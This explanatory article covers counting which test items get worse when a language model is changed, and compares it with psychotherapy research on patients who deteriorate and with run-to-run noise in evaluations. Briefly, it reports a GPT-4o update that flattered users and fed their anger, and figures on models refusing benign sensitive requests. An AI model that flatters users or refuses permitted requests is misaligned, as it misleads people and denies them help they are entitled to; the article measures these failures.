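# Counting what gets worse when a behavioural intervention is applied to a language model

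## What does it mean for a model to get worse on an item?

A behavioural intervention is any change that people make to a language model to alter how it behaves. The easiest to apply is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal activations while it runs, to push its answers towards a trait such as honesty. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a chosen set of example answers. Preference training rewards the kinds of answer that people, or models used in their place, rate higher. A model update replaces the model with a new version and usually combines many changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for GPT-4o updates, the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into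 one model.

To find out whether an intervention worked, evaluators usually run the model on the same test prompts before and after, and compare the average scores. Each test prompt or scenario is an item. In the simplest case, the model either passes or fails each item, and the average is the share it passes. For example, if an item is a request for help with a fraud, the model passes if it declines and fails if it helps.

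Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. The more basic quantity is therefore the pass probability, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) defines formally. A trial is one response to one item, which a grader marks 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The pass probability is the chance of a 1, and it can be estimated by running repeated trials. If a model passes an item in 40 of 50 trials, the estimate is 0.8. Each item has two pass probabilities, one before the intervention and one after.

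### The four cells

Suppose first that the evaluator collects one answer per item before the intervention and one after. Each item then falls into one of four cells.

| | Pass after | Fail after |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass before** | *a* (pass/pass) | *b* (pass/fail, a negative flip) |
| **Fail before** | *c* (fail/pass, a positive flip) | *d* (fail/fail) |

With *N* items in all, the average before is (*a* + *b*)/*N* and the average after is (*a* + *c*)/*N*. Subtract one from the other and *a* drops out:

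change in the average = (*c* − *b*)/*N*

The difference *c* − *b* is the net change, and the sum *c* + *b* is the gross change. The average depends only on the net change. Take 100 items of which the model passes 60 at the start, and two interventions that each raise the average by 2 points:

| | Pass/pass | Pass/fail | Fail/pass | Fail/fail | Average | Gross change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
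| Fixes 2 items, loses none | 60 | 0 | 2 | 38 | 60 → 62 | 2 |
| Fixes 20 items, loses 18 | 42 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 60 → 62 | 38 |

In the lower row, 30% of the items that the model used to pass now fail. Readers can't work this out from the averages. A move from 60 to 62 implies only that the model lost between 0 and 38 items, since 38 items fail afterwards. In general, the upper limit is the number of items that passed before or the number that fail afterwards, whichever is smaller. The limit is lower near the top of the scale, so a model that goes from 98 passes to 99 can have lost at most one item.

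*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) provides a filled-in table for a real model. It compares "base" models with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and preference training. The items were 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one grammatical and one not, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For Gemma 4 (31B), both versions passed 78.2% of the items and neither passed 4.5%. Only the base model passed another 14.5% (losses), and only the post-trained model passed 2.9% (gains), for a net fall of 11.6 points. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families, but the ratio varied widely. It was 5 to 1 for Gemma 4 but only 1.4 to 1 for Qwen 3.5, which makes Qwen's gross change (losses plus gains) six times its net change. Some of the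 losses and gains may come from the format, because the post-trained models saw the sentences inside their chat format and the base models saw plain text.

The fail/fail cell also needs care, because *d* counts every item that fails both times, even if its answer changes. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) studies Huginn, a model that runs its working state through the same layers repeatedly, and tracks its answers from an early pass to the last one. On 128 questions, 24 answers went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, a net gain of 13.28 percentage points. Another 30 went from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Such changes hardly matter on a quiz, but they might matter a great deal on a safety item, because a mildly bad answer can become a dangerous one and the item is still counted as fail/fail.

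### Three senses of "worse"

A statement that an item "got worse" can mean at least three things, and published counts use all of them.

A model gets worse on an item in the weakest sense if one answer flips from pass to fail, and in a stronger sense if its probability of passing falls. Either can easily happen without the other. Suppose an item's pass probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, a serious decline. An evaluator who draws one answer from each version of the model sees a negative flip with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The two answers get the same verdict with probability 0.58, and the item appears to improve with probability 0.06. An item whose pass probability has not changed can also flip from pass to fail through run-to-run noise.

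Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how well single answers detect reliable declines across real model updates. They ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared every pair of versions, which makes 2,700 comparisons. Judged on all the runs, the item had reliably got worse in 202 of them. They then drew one stored answer per item and model, as an ordinary evaluation would. Of the 202 declines, 87 showed up as a negative flip, 105 as no change and 10 as an improvement. The single draws produced 175 negative flips in total, of which about half belonged to items that had reliably declined and eight to items that had reliably improved.

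When each item has a pass probability, the net change is the mean of the item-by-item differences and the gross change is the mean of their absolute sizes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and estimated both quantities from 20 runs with the added text and 20 without it. For Grok 4.20 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the average moved by 0.1 points. The mean absolute change was 5.4 points after a correction for sampling noise, and the worst-hit tenth of the questions lost 21.4 points on average.

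*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) lists three patterns that could produce a 2-point gain: a small improvement on every item, a large improvement on a few, or gains on some items and losses on others. In the first pattern, no item's pass probability has fallen, but comparing a single answer to each item before and after the intervention would still show some items changing from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

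The third sense is that the fall is large enough to matter, which requires choosing a threshold. Xu and Wu required a drop of at least 0.2 in pass probability as well as a statistical test. (Psychotherapy researchers handle the statistical half with the reliable change index, which compares a patient's change with the error expected from the measurement alone.) From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3% of the prompts got better by this standard and 8.3% got worse. The average gain is close to the 2 points in the invented example above, with fewer losses than in that example's lower row. The share that counts as worse depends on the threshold; on a set of 100 hard mathematics problems, 6 items counted as worse after the same update at a threshold of 0.2, and 3 at a threshold of 0.25.

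Other counts have no threshold. Researchers who study steering vectors often score an item by the gap between the model's internal scores for the intended answer and for the opposite one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a sample anti-steerable if steering shrinks this gap by any amount. Using the same kind of count, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way, even though the mean moved the right way. The 43% figure doesn't show that steering does five times the damage of the model update that scored 8.3%, because it includes tiny shifts that may never change an answer, while the 8.3% leaves out any change below 0.2.

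A threshold of 0.2 also works poorly for rare, serious failures. If a model's chance of refusing to help with a weapon drops from 1.00 to 0.95, one request in twenty now succeeds, but the item isn't counted as worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) uses a criterion based on the user's trust instead of the size of the change. It defines an update as compatible with a user if the new version recommends the right action in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version recommended the right action. In a hospital tool that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, a new error does the most harm for the kind of patient whose predictions staff have stopped checking. Under this definition, a single such error makes the update incompatible, however many other predictions improve.

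### What the count is a count of

So far an item has meant a prompt. It can stand for other things, and the choice can change the answer by a lot.

The measured size of a decline depends on the unit being scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups its 544 prompts into 136 families of four and scores the same responses by prompt and by family. One measure is the chance that a model gets a prompt right in four tries out of four, and a stricter one is the chance that it gets all sixteen tries across a family right. If a model's pass probability falls by 2 points on each of the four prompts, from 0.98 to 0.96, the first measure falls by 7 points, from 92% to 85%, and the second falls by 20 points, from 72% to 52%.

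In alignment testing, the unit is often a scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes an automated behavioural audit of this kind. An investigator model probes each Claude model in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, or roughly two sessions per scenario. The investigator improvises, so the sessions before and after an intervention share a scenario description but not the same text. Such an audit can compare averages well enough, but two improvised sessions are very weak evidence that a model got worse on a particular scenario.

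A unit can also be a group of users. In Chen and Jumelet's data, post-training made Gemma 4 lose items at a rate of 25.4% in languages with little or no web text and 8.0% in the best-resourced languages, even though its average fell by similar amounts in the two groups (7.5 and 7.1 points). The averages count every language equally, whatever its number of items, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would not be exact. The overall fall is 11.6 points if every sentence pair counts equally and 9.5 if every language does.

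Finally, two training runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce different models. Showing that a method of preference training causes losses, and not just that one trained model has them, therefore requires several runs. Testing one model on a thousand extra items is no substitute. Similarly, more samples per prompt give a more precise estimate for the prompts already in the test, but only more prompts can show how the model behaves on others. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a test of 10 prompts on which a model's refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 points during training. The effect disappeared with 50 prompts, and even that larger test, with four samples per prompt, could not reliably detect a change much below 11 points.

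### Worse in which direction?

These counts can't be interpreted until the evaluator has defined what a pass is. For example, refusing more often is an improvement when a user asks for help with a crime, but it makes the model worse when a nurse asks about a lethal dose.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show a gain and a loss from the same system prompt. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt of the claude.ai website. On benign requests about sensitive subjects, refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. This is probably a very good trade, but the gain is 4.86 percentage points and the loss is 0.34, so if real traffic held more than about 14 such benign requests for every harmful one, the prompt would cause more wrong refusals than it prevented harmful answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad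 each kind of error is, which counting can't determine. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

Some safety interventions make a model refuse more on some prompts and less on others. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests and offer psychological support. The trained model complied with almost no requests on the main refusal benchmark and refused fewer benign requests than the original model. But its safety rate on adversarial prompts outside the training topics was well below the original's.

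Some answers are neither clear passes nor clear failures. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares two methods of making a model safer, using benign prompts that look harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised full refusals from 26.23% to 39.88%. The paper's own method raised them only to 30.11%, but produced partial refusals on a further 9.70%. If only full compliance counts as a pass, the two methods score about the same, at 59% and 60%. If partial refusals also pass, the new method leads by nearly ten points. Xu and Wu found the same problem with formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on instruction following under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below under grading that allowed differences in surface format. Those formatting failures matter to a program that has to parse the output, though a human reader might never notice them.

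However a loss is defined, an evaluator can count losses only on items that somebody has written. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. But it had no deployment test for sycophancy, so a table of flips on the existing tests might also have looked fine. Where the items do exist, an evaluator who has scored them before and after the intervention already has the data to count the losses. Should an alignment evaluation report these losses beside the average?

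## What did psychotherapy research learn by counting patients who deteriorated?

Psychotherapy researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether treatment makes some patients worse. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had claimed that patients in therapy recovered no more often than people who went without it. Early trials gave little reason to doubt him, because treated and untreated groups ended up with similar averages. In 1966 the psychologist Allen Bergin looked at the individual patients behind those averages. *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) reports that, in seven such studies, Bergin found that untreated people mostly improved a little, while treated people varied far more, ranging "all the way from marked improvement to marked deterioration".

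The wider spread is evidence that therapy harmed some patients, even though its average effect was about zero. If therapy had done nothing, or had helped everyone by the same amount, the spread would not have changed. A wider spread means that the effect differed between patients, and effects that differ but average zero must be negative for some people. In the terms used above for test items, the gross change was large and the net change was close to zero. This inference requires groups that were alike at the start, but Bergin noted that they often differed in how ill they were, and people in the control groups often found help elsewhere. Nevertheless, by 1971 Bergin had collected 30 studies in which some treated patients deteriorated more than comparable controls.

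Most readers focused on the other half of the finding, that some patients had improved far more than untreated people, because it answered Eysenck. Barlow argues that the large trials of the following decades established that therapy works but kept reporting averages and response rates, which can't show whether therapy harmed anyone.

### When has a patient really changed?

To count patients who deteriorated, a researcher has to decide how much a patient's score must worsen to qualify as deterioration. The psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues proposed the usual rule in 1984, and Jacobson and Paula Truax set out the standard version in 1991.

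The rule treats each questionnaire score as the patient's true score plus a random error. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences between people. The rest is error, so the error variance is SD² × (1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Its square root is the typical error in one score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

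A change involves two scores and therefore two errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, which makes the typical error in a change larger by a factor of √2:

standard error of the difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

The reliable change index (RCI) is the patient's change divided by this figure. If the true score has not changed and the errors follow a normal distribution, the index falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. According to *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (Evans, 2025), the 1984 formula lacked the √2, and two other researchers added it in 1986. Without it, about 17% of unchanged patients would have counted as changed. Evans also simulated people whose true scores did not change, and the corrected index classed 2.6% as reliably worse and 2.3% as reliably better.

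The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 with higher scores for worse symptoms, makes a convenient example. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, give it an SD of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84:

- standard error of measurement = 5.4 × √0.16 = 2.16
- standard error of the difference = √2 × 2.16 = 3.05
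- smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 3.05 = 5.99, or 6 points in practice

Suppose a patient scores 14 before therapy and 19 after it. The index is 5/3.05 = 1.64, which is below 1.96, so the patient has not reliably changed. If the second score were 20, the index would be 1.97 and the patient would have reliably deteriorated. England's National Health Service uses the same 6-point threshold, and *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* (Tickell, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applied it.

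Jacobson and Truax kept a separate test for whether a change matters to the patient's life. It asks whether the patient has crossed a line between the scores typical of patients and those typical of the general population. One way to draw the line puts it equally many SDs from the two means:

cut-off = (SD of patients × mean of population + SD of population × mean of patients) / (sum of the two SDs)

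On the PHQ-9, the health service uses a fixed cut-off of 10. A patient who goes from 14 to 8 counts as recovered, because the change is reliable and ends below the cut-off. One who goes from 11 to 9 also ends below it, but noise could easily produce a change that small. The patient who went from 14 to 20 was above the cut-off throughout, so the cut-off doesn't register that decline. The most depressed patients, those who start at 22 or above, can never count as reliably deteriorated, because the scale stops at 27 and they can't get 6 points worse.

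The 6-point threshold depends on which SD and which reliability the researcher uses, so it is not a fixed property of the questionnaire. Michael Lambert, who spent a decade tracking patients in routine care, used a 45-question measure with a threshold of 14 points. His *Presidential address* (2007) gives two reliabilities for it. The first, 0.93, measures how well the questions agree with each other on a single occasion, and the second, 0.84, measures how well untreated people's scores agree across two occasions. With an SD of 19, the first gives a threshold of 14 points and the second gives 21. Neither is clearly right, because the first ignores ordinary day-to-day ups and downs, while the second counts any real change between the two occasions as error.

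Lambert prefers fixed thresholds because they let every study use the same standard. Evans objects that the SD should come from the data at hand, but Evans's simulation also shows how this can misclassify people. One version leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest tenth of first scores, roughly as if a clinic had turned away mild cases and referred severe ones on. The SD fell from 1.00 to about 0.53, which lowered the threshold from 1.24 to about 0.65. The changes were still pure noise, with an SD of about 0.60, so more than a quarter of these unchanged people would count as reliably changed. The error comes from combining the SD of a narrow group with the reliability of a broad one, and it can easily occur in trials that admit only people above a certain score.

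### What the counts found

In Lambert's summary of the trial literature, 35% to 40% of patients get no benefit and perhaps 5% to 10% deteriorate. Three meta-analyses of depression treatments give more detail, though their methods for obtaining rates differ greatly.

Karyotaki and colleagues made the most direct count, using the individual records of 3,805 adults from 13 trials of self-guided online therapy, in which people work through lessons without a therapist. By the index, 5.8% of the treated group and 9.1% of the controls got reliably worse, an odds ratio of 0.62. When the researchers counted any rise of a point or more, the rates were 26.2% and 35.3%. About a quarter of participants never gave a final score, and more people dropped out of the therapy groups (28.4%) than the control groups (22%). The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. If people who were getting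 worse were more likely to quit, the therapy figure is too low, but it would match the control figure only if more than half of the extra dropouts had reliably deteriorated.

Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues (2018), in *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression*, used published deterioration rates from trials of face-to-face and guided therapies. Only 18 of 289 otherwise eligible trials reported deterioration, according to a summary by the National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research. In those 18 trials, the risk of deterioration in therapy was 0.39 times the risk in the control groups, and the median rate in therapy was 4%. The trials defined deterioration differently, so Cuijpers and colleagues pooled only the ratios. It isn't clear why the other trials didn't report deterioration. If researchers were more willing to publish reassuring figures, the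 ratio makes therapy look safer than it is.

In *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) used 40 trials with young people to estimate rates of reliable deterioration and improvement. Deterioration was 6% in therapy and 13% in control groups, while improvement was 54% in therapy and 32% in control groups. The number of young people who need to be treated to prevent one case of deterioration is given as 5.1 in the abstract but 12.8 in the results section. Only 12.8 is consistent with the deterioration rates.

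| | Source of the rates | Worse in therapy | Worse in control groups | Therapy relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karyotaki and colleagues, reliable change | individual records | 5.8% | 9.1% | odds ratio 0.62 |
| Karyotaki and colleagues, one point or more | individual records | 26.2% | 35.3% | |
| *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* | published rates, mixed definitions | 4% (median) | not pooled | risk ratio 0.39 |
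| Cuijpers and colleagues, young people | estimates from group averages | 6% | 13% | risk ratio 0.40 |

The last row is an estimate, not a count of patients. Trials of therapy for young people usually publish only the mean and SD of each group's scores. Cuijpers and colleagues therefore set a cut-off relative to the mean score before treatment, assumed that the scores after treatment followed a normal curve, and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond the cut-off. An earlier check found a correlation of 0.94 between rates estimated this way and published rates, but it covered response and remission, not deterioration. Deterioration sits in the far tail of the curve, where a wrong assumption about the curve's shape distorts the estimate most.

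The method also works without each patient's paired scores, so it can't distinguish a patient who got worse from one who started out worse than average and stayed there. The researchers assumed a reliability of 0.75, which puts the cut-off 1.96 × √2 × √0.25 = 1.39 SDs above the starting mean. If nobody's score changed, about 8% of patients would still lie beyond that point and appear to have deteriorated.

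The 6% and the 13% therefore contain no information beyond the averages and SDs used to estimate them. If therapy lowers a group's mean score and leaves the spread unchanged, the estimated deterioration rate has to fall. Only individual records can show whether a count of patients who got worse provides information that the average doesn't. In Karyotaki's records, online therapy produced a small average benefit and fewer reliable declines, so the count and the average agree.

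### Worse during therapy, or because of it?

In all three meta-analyses, people with depression got worse more often without therapy than with it. A 6% deterioration rate among treated patients doesn't alone show that therapy harmed them, because people with depression get worse for many reasons. But the same rate would be alarming if only 2% of untreated people had deteriorated. Readers need an untreated group to tell these situations apart.

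*The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues, 2019) examines a single case closely. L., a man of 60, had 30 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and by the end his scores on two questionnaires were reliably worse. The therapist had delivered the treatment skilfully, and L. was satisfied with it and blamed his decline on the therapy ending. He was one of five patients out of 72 who had reliably deteriorated on at least one measure. That count should be compared with the number expected from noise alone, which is three or four out of 72 unchanged patients if the two questionnaires have independent errors.

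Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues draw on earlier writers who distinguish deterioration, which means ending therapy worse than one began, from harm, which means that therapy caused the decline. Either can occur without the other. Therapy may slow an illness that was getting worse anyway, so the patient deteriorates but still benefits. It may also hinder a recovery that would have happened by itself. That patient improves, and so is not counted as having deteriorated, but would have done better without treatment.

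A control group doesn't show who was harmed, either. Suppose the rates of 6% and 13% were exact. Therapy might have caused none of the 6% and prevented seven cases in every hundred patients. Or it might have caused all of the 6% and prevented thirteen other cases. The totals would be the same, so they can't show how many patients therapy harmed, just as two average scores can't show how many test items a model lost. No trial can distinguish these possibilities, because each patient either gets the therapy or doesn't.

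The type of control matters too. In the trials with young people, therapy produced 2.21 times as many responders as a waiting list but only 1.34 times as many as usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues didn't break deterioration down by type of control, so their 13% is an average across quite different kinds of control group.

Controls can also show how much of a count is noise. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, randomly assigned 968 people to different kinds of training in supportive conversation and applied the index to each person's performance. Among those who got no feedback, 2.9% reliably improved and 1.6% reliably declined, close to the 2.5% each way that noise alone should produce. With feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved, far more than noise would produce, and only 0.4% declined. In Karyotaki's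 untreated group, by contrast, 9.1% got reliably worse. That is well above the noise level, so most of those declines were probably real, unless the trials' thresholds were too low for the reason Evans's simulation illustrates.

Lambert's group brought a comparison of this kind into everyday practice. They sorted 11,492 patients into 50 groups by their score at the first session and modelled the usual course of recovery for each group. Each new patient's weekly score is then compared with the usual course for people who started at the same level. The therapist gets a yellow warning if the patient is among the worst 15%, and a red one if the patient is among the worst 10%. Lambert reports that these warnings improved outcomes and reduced the number of patients who ended up worse. Therapists seem to need them, since they notice failing treatments less often than their patients do. Matching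 on the first score also partly controls for regression to the mean, the tendency of people who start with extreme scores to drift back towards the average with or without treatment. But everyone in Lambert's comparison was in treatment, so a red warning shows only that a patient is doing badly compared with others in therapy.

### One in seventeen, or one in five?

In *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, McAleavey (2022) sharply criticised the figures for young people, objecting first to the label. Cuijpers and colleagues had called deterioration beyond the index's threshold "clinically significant", but the index tests only whether a change differs from zero. McAleavey is right about this, and the objection also applies to Karyotaki and colleagues, who use the same label.

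The second objection was that the index leaves most of the picture blank. It classed 40% of the treated patients and 55% of the controls as neither better nor worse. McAleavey set out to recover the missing part from the published percentages alone. The calculation measures change in units of the standard error of the difference, with negative numbers for improvement, and assumes that the changes follow a normal curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If 54% of patients reliably improved, 54% of the curve lies below −1.96. If 6% reliably deteriorated, 94% lies below +1.96. On a standard normal curve those shares correspond to 0.1004 and 1.5548, so

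(−1.96 − *m*)/*s* = 0.1004

(1.96 − *m*)/*s* = 1.5548

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 3.92/*s* = 1.4544. Hence *s* = 2.695, which McAleavey rounds to 2.70, and *m* = −2.23.

This spread includes measurement error, which has a standard deviation of exactly 1 in these units. Variances of independent quantities add, so the spread of the true changes is

√(2.695² − 1²) = 2.50

Removing the noise doesn't change the mean, so zero is 2.23/2.50 = 0.89 standard deviations above it, and 19% of a normal distribution lies above that point. By this calculation, about one treated patient in five truly got worse. For the control groups, the mean is −0.81 and the true spread is 2.24, so the same calculation gives 36%.

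The title of the reply makes it sound as if noise had hidden two thirds of the damage. It hadn't. The same curves give the share of patients beyond any threshold, with the noise left in or taken out:

| Worse by more than | Therapy, with noise | Therapy, noise removed | Controls, with noise | Controls, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% | 37% | 36% |
| 1 standard error of the difference | 12% | 10% | 23% | 21% |
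| 1.96 standard errors | 6% | 5% | 13% | 11% |

At every threshold, removing the noise lowers the rate slightly. The jump from 6% to 19% comes entirely from moving the threshold to zero, which counts every worsening, however small. Roughly half of the 19% got worse by less than one standard error, or about 3 points on the PHQ-9 in the example above. McAleavey defends the zero threshold by arguing that patients should not become more depressed during treatment, so any true worsening is a serious problem. That is a reasonable standard for therapy, but worsening by half a point over three months is hardly the same kind of event as worsening by 6 points.

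The calculation holds up fairly well against sampling error. If either of the two published rates for therapy moves to either end of its confidence interval, the answer stays between 16% and 21%. The result depends much more on the assumption that changes follow a normal curve, as McAleavey acknowledges. A normal curve can't represent a separate group of patients who stayed the same, and if many patients did, fewer than 19% got worse. McAleavey also treats the 54% and the 6% as shares of a distribution of changes. The description by Cuijpers and colleagues implies that they came from the spread of final scores, which also reflects lasting differences between patients. Subtracting measurement error doesn't remove those differences. Cuijpers and colleagues do not seem to have published a response.

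So neither headline can be trusted much as a count of young people harmed. The individual records from online therapy better show how much the threshold matters. In the treated group, the rate of any worsening was more than four times the rate of reliable worsening. The ranking of therapy and control was the same under both definitions. Reporting a single deterioration rate means choosing a threshold, and that choice can change the result by a factor of three or four.

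### Two measurements are too few

McAleavey concluded in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (2024) that the index is rarely the best method available, largely because it misses so many real changes. According to a 2023 supplement to that article, the index detects a true change equal to one standard error of the difference only 17% of the time. With the supplement's slightly smaller error figure for the PHQ-9, the index detects a true 3-point change 21% of the time and a true 6-point change 63% of the time.

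When the index detects a small change, it exaggerates it, because a small change passes the threshold only when measurement error adds to it. In the 17% case, the observed change is on average about 2.5 times the true one. The supplement also simulates 50,000 patients who improve by 5 points on average, on a scale where a reliable change takes about 14 points. Among the patients classed as reliably worse, the scores overstated the deterioration by about 8 points. Many of these patients would score better at the next measurement without any help.

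For a quick judgement, McAleavey suggests looking at the direction of the change and ignoring the threshold. For a true change of 3 points on the PHQ-9, this is correct 83% of the time, compared with 21% for the index. The comparison is a bit unfair to the index because it counts every result of "no reliable change" as a mistake, when that result only means the evidence is too weak. Going by direction alone would also label about half of all unchanged patients as worse. That may be acceptable when a therapist is deciding which patients to follow up with next week, but it makes the method a poor basis for a published claim about how many people a treatment harmed.

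The 2024 article's more basic criticism is that two noisy scores can't separate change from error, whatever formula a researcher applies. Separating them takes more scores. If a patient could give four independent answers to the PHQ-9 before therapy and four after, the standard error of the difference would halve and the smallest reliable change would drop from 6 points to 3. But people remember what they ticked an hour ago, and their mood shifts over several weeks, so Lambert's weekly scores are about as close as a clinic can get. Language model evaluators don't have this problem. Xu and Wu could run each of their items 50 times on the same model, and an evaluator can run each item another 50 times with no intervention.

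## How many items would change if the intervention did nothing?

In a rerun control, evaluators run the unchanged language model on every item twice and compare the two runs as if an intervention had taken place in between. The untreated group therefore contains exactly the same items as the treated group, whereas a psychotherapy trial can't have the same individuals in both. No intervention can have caused the losses between the two unchanged runs, so they show how many losses to expect from noise.

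### Flips by chance

Suppose the model passes an item with probability *p*, and the two runs are independent. It passes and then fails with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and it fails and then passes with the same probability. Adding the two gives

chance of a flip between two runs = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9 the chance of a flip is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. On 1,000 items like this, an evaluator should expect about 180 flips, about 90 of which look like losses. The losses and gains nearly cancel, so the average typically moves by only about 1.3 points (the net change has a standard deviation of √180, or about 13 items). With 10,000 items the average typically moves by only 0.4 points, but about 18% of the items still flip.

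Real tests mix easy and hard items, which lowers the number of flips. Here are three tests of 1,000 items, all with an average of 90%:

| Pass probabilities | Data variance | Prediction variance | Expected flips | Apparent losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items at 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 180 | 90 |
| 800 items at 1.0, 200 at 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 100 | 50 |
| 900 items at 1.0, 100 at 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

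The variance columns follow Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, who distinguishes two kinds of noise in a test score. Prediction noise arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might contain more hard ones. With one answer per item, the variances add up:

total variance = variance of *p* across items (data) + average of *p*(1 − *p*) (prediction)

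The total is 0.09 in every row, and the flip rate is twice the prediction variance, so an evaluator can't tell from the average alone whether to expect 180 flips or none. Wang's results offer a starting guess, because pass probabilities on real benchmarks fit a particular U-shaped curve, with most items near 0 or 1. On that curve the prediction variance is half the total, so the expected flip rate is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* now stands for the average. A test with an average of 90% would show about 90 flips per 1,000 items, including 45 apparent losses. However, Wang's benchmarks all tested whether answers were correct, and safety tests may behave differently.

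Now suppose that an intervention changes an item's pass probability from *p* to *q*. The chance of a flip is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and rearranging gives

chance of a flip = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The sum *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) is the average flip rate we would expect from rerun controls of the two versions. Only (*p* − *q*)² comes from the change in pass probability. In the earlier example of an item that falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of a flip is 0.42, of which 0.33 is rerun noise and 0.09 is the real change. Noise therefore accounts for almost four fifths of the flips, even with a decline this serious.

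Wang found a similar balance when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. Pairing cancels out question difficulty, so data noise reflects only how much the real difference between the models varies from question to question. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the one from prediction noise. Its square was therefore less than a quarter as large, so by the formula above, more than 80% of the flips between two models with similar averages would be noise. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified coding tasks, the ratio of standard errors was about one sixth, which makes the noise share 97%.

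One exception is CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated when the models ran with little randomness. But a table of flips from single runs of two similar models will usually be mostly noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, calls sampling noise "usually minimal" for right-or-wrong items, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's measurements. The chapter is still right that, without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a model is unusually weak on an item or was just unlucky.

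### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Sampling is the most obvious source of such changes. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed at least once across the five runs for 12.6% to 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model.

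Those percentages are not comparable with 2*p*(1 − *p*), because five runs have more chances to disagree than two. At *p* = 0.9, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but five runs fail to agree unanimously 41% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered 92.6% of the five responses on average, which implies that any two runs differed on roughly 10% to 15% of the requests, not 23.6%. The rate also depends heavily on which requests the test contains. Larsen classed 89% of the requests about copyright as unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm.

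Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, the labels changed between runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of the requests. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the makeup of the batch can change the order of the calculations. Because computers round the result of each calculation, a different order can produce slightly different results. When two words are almost tied, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

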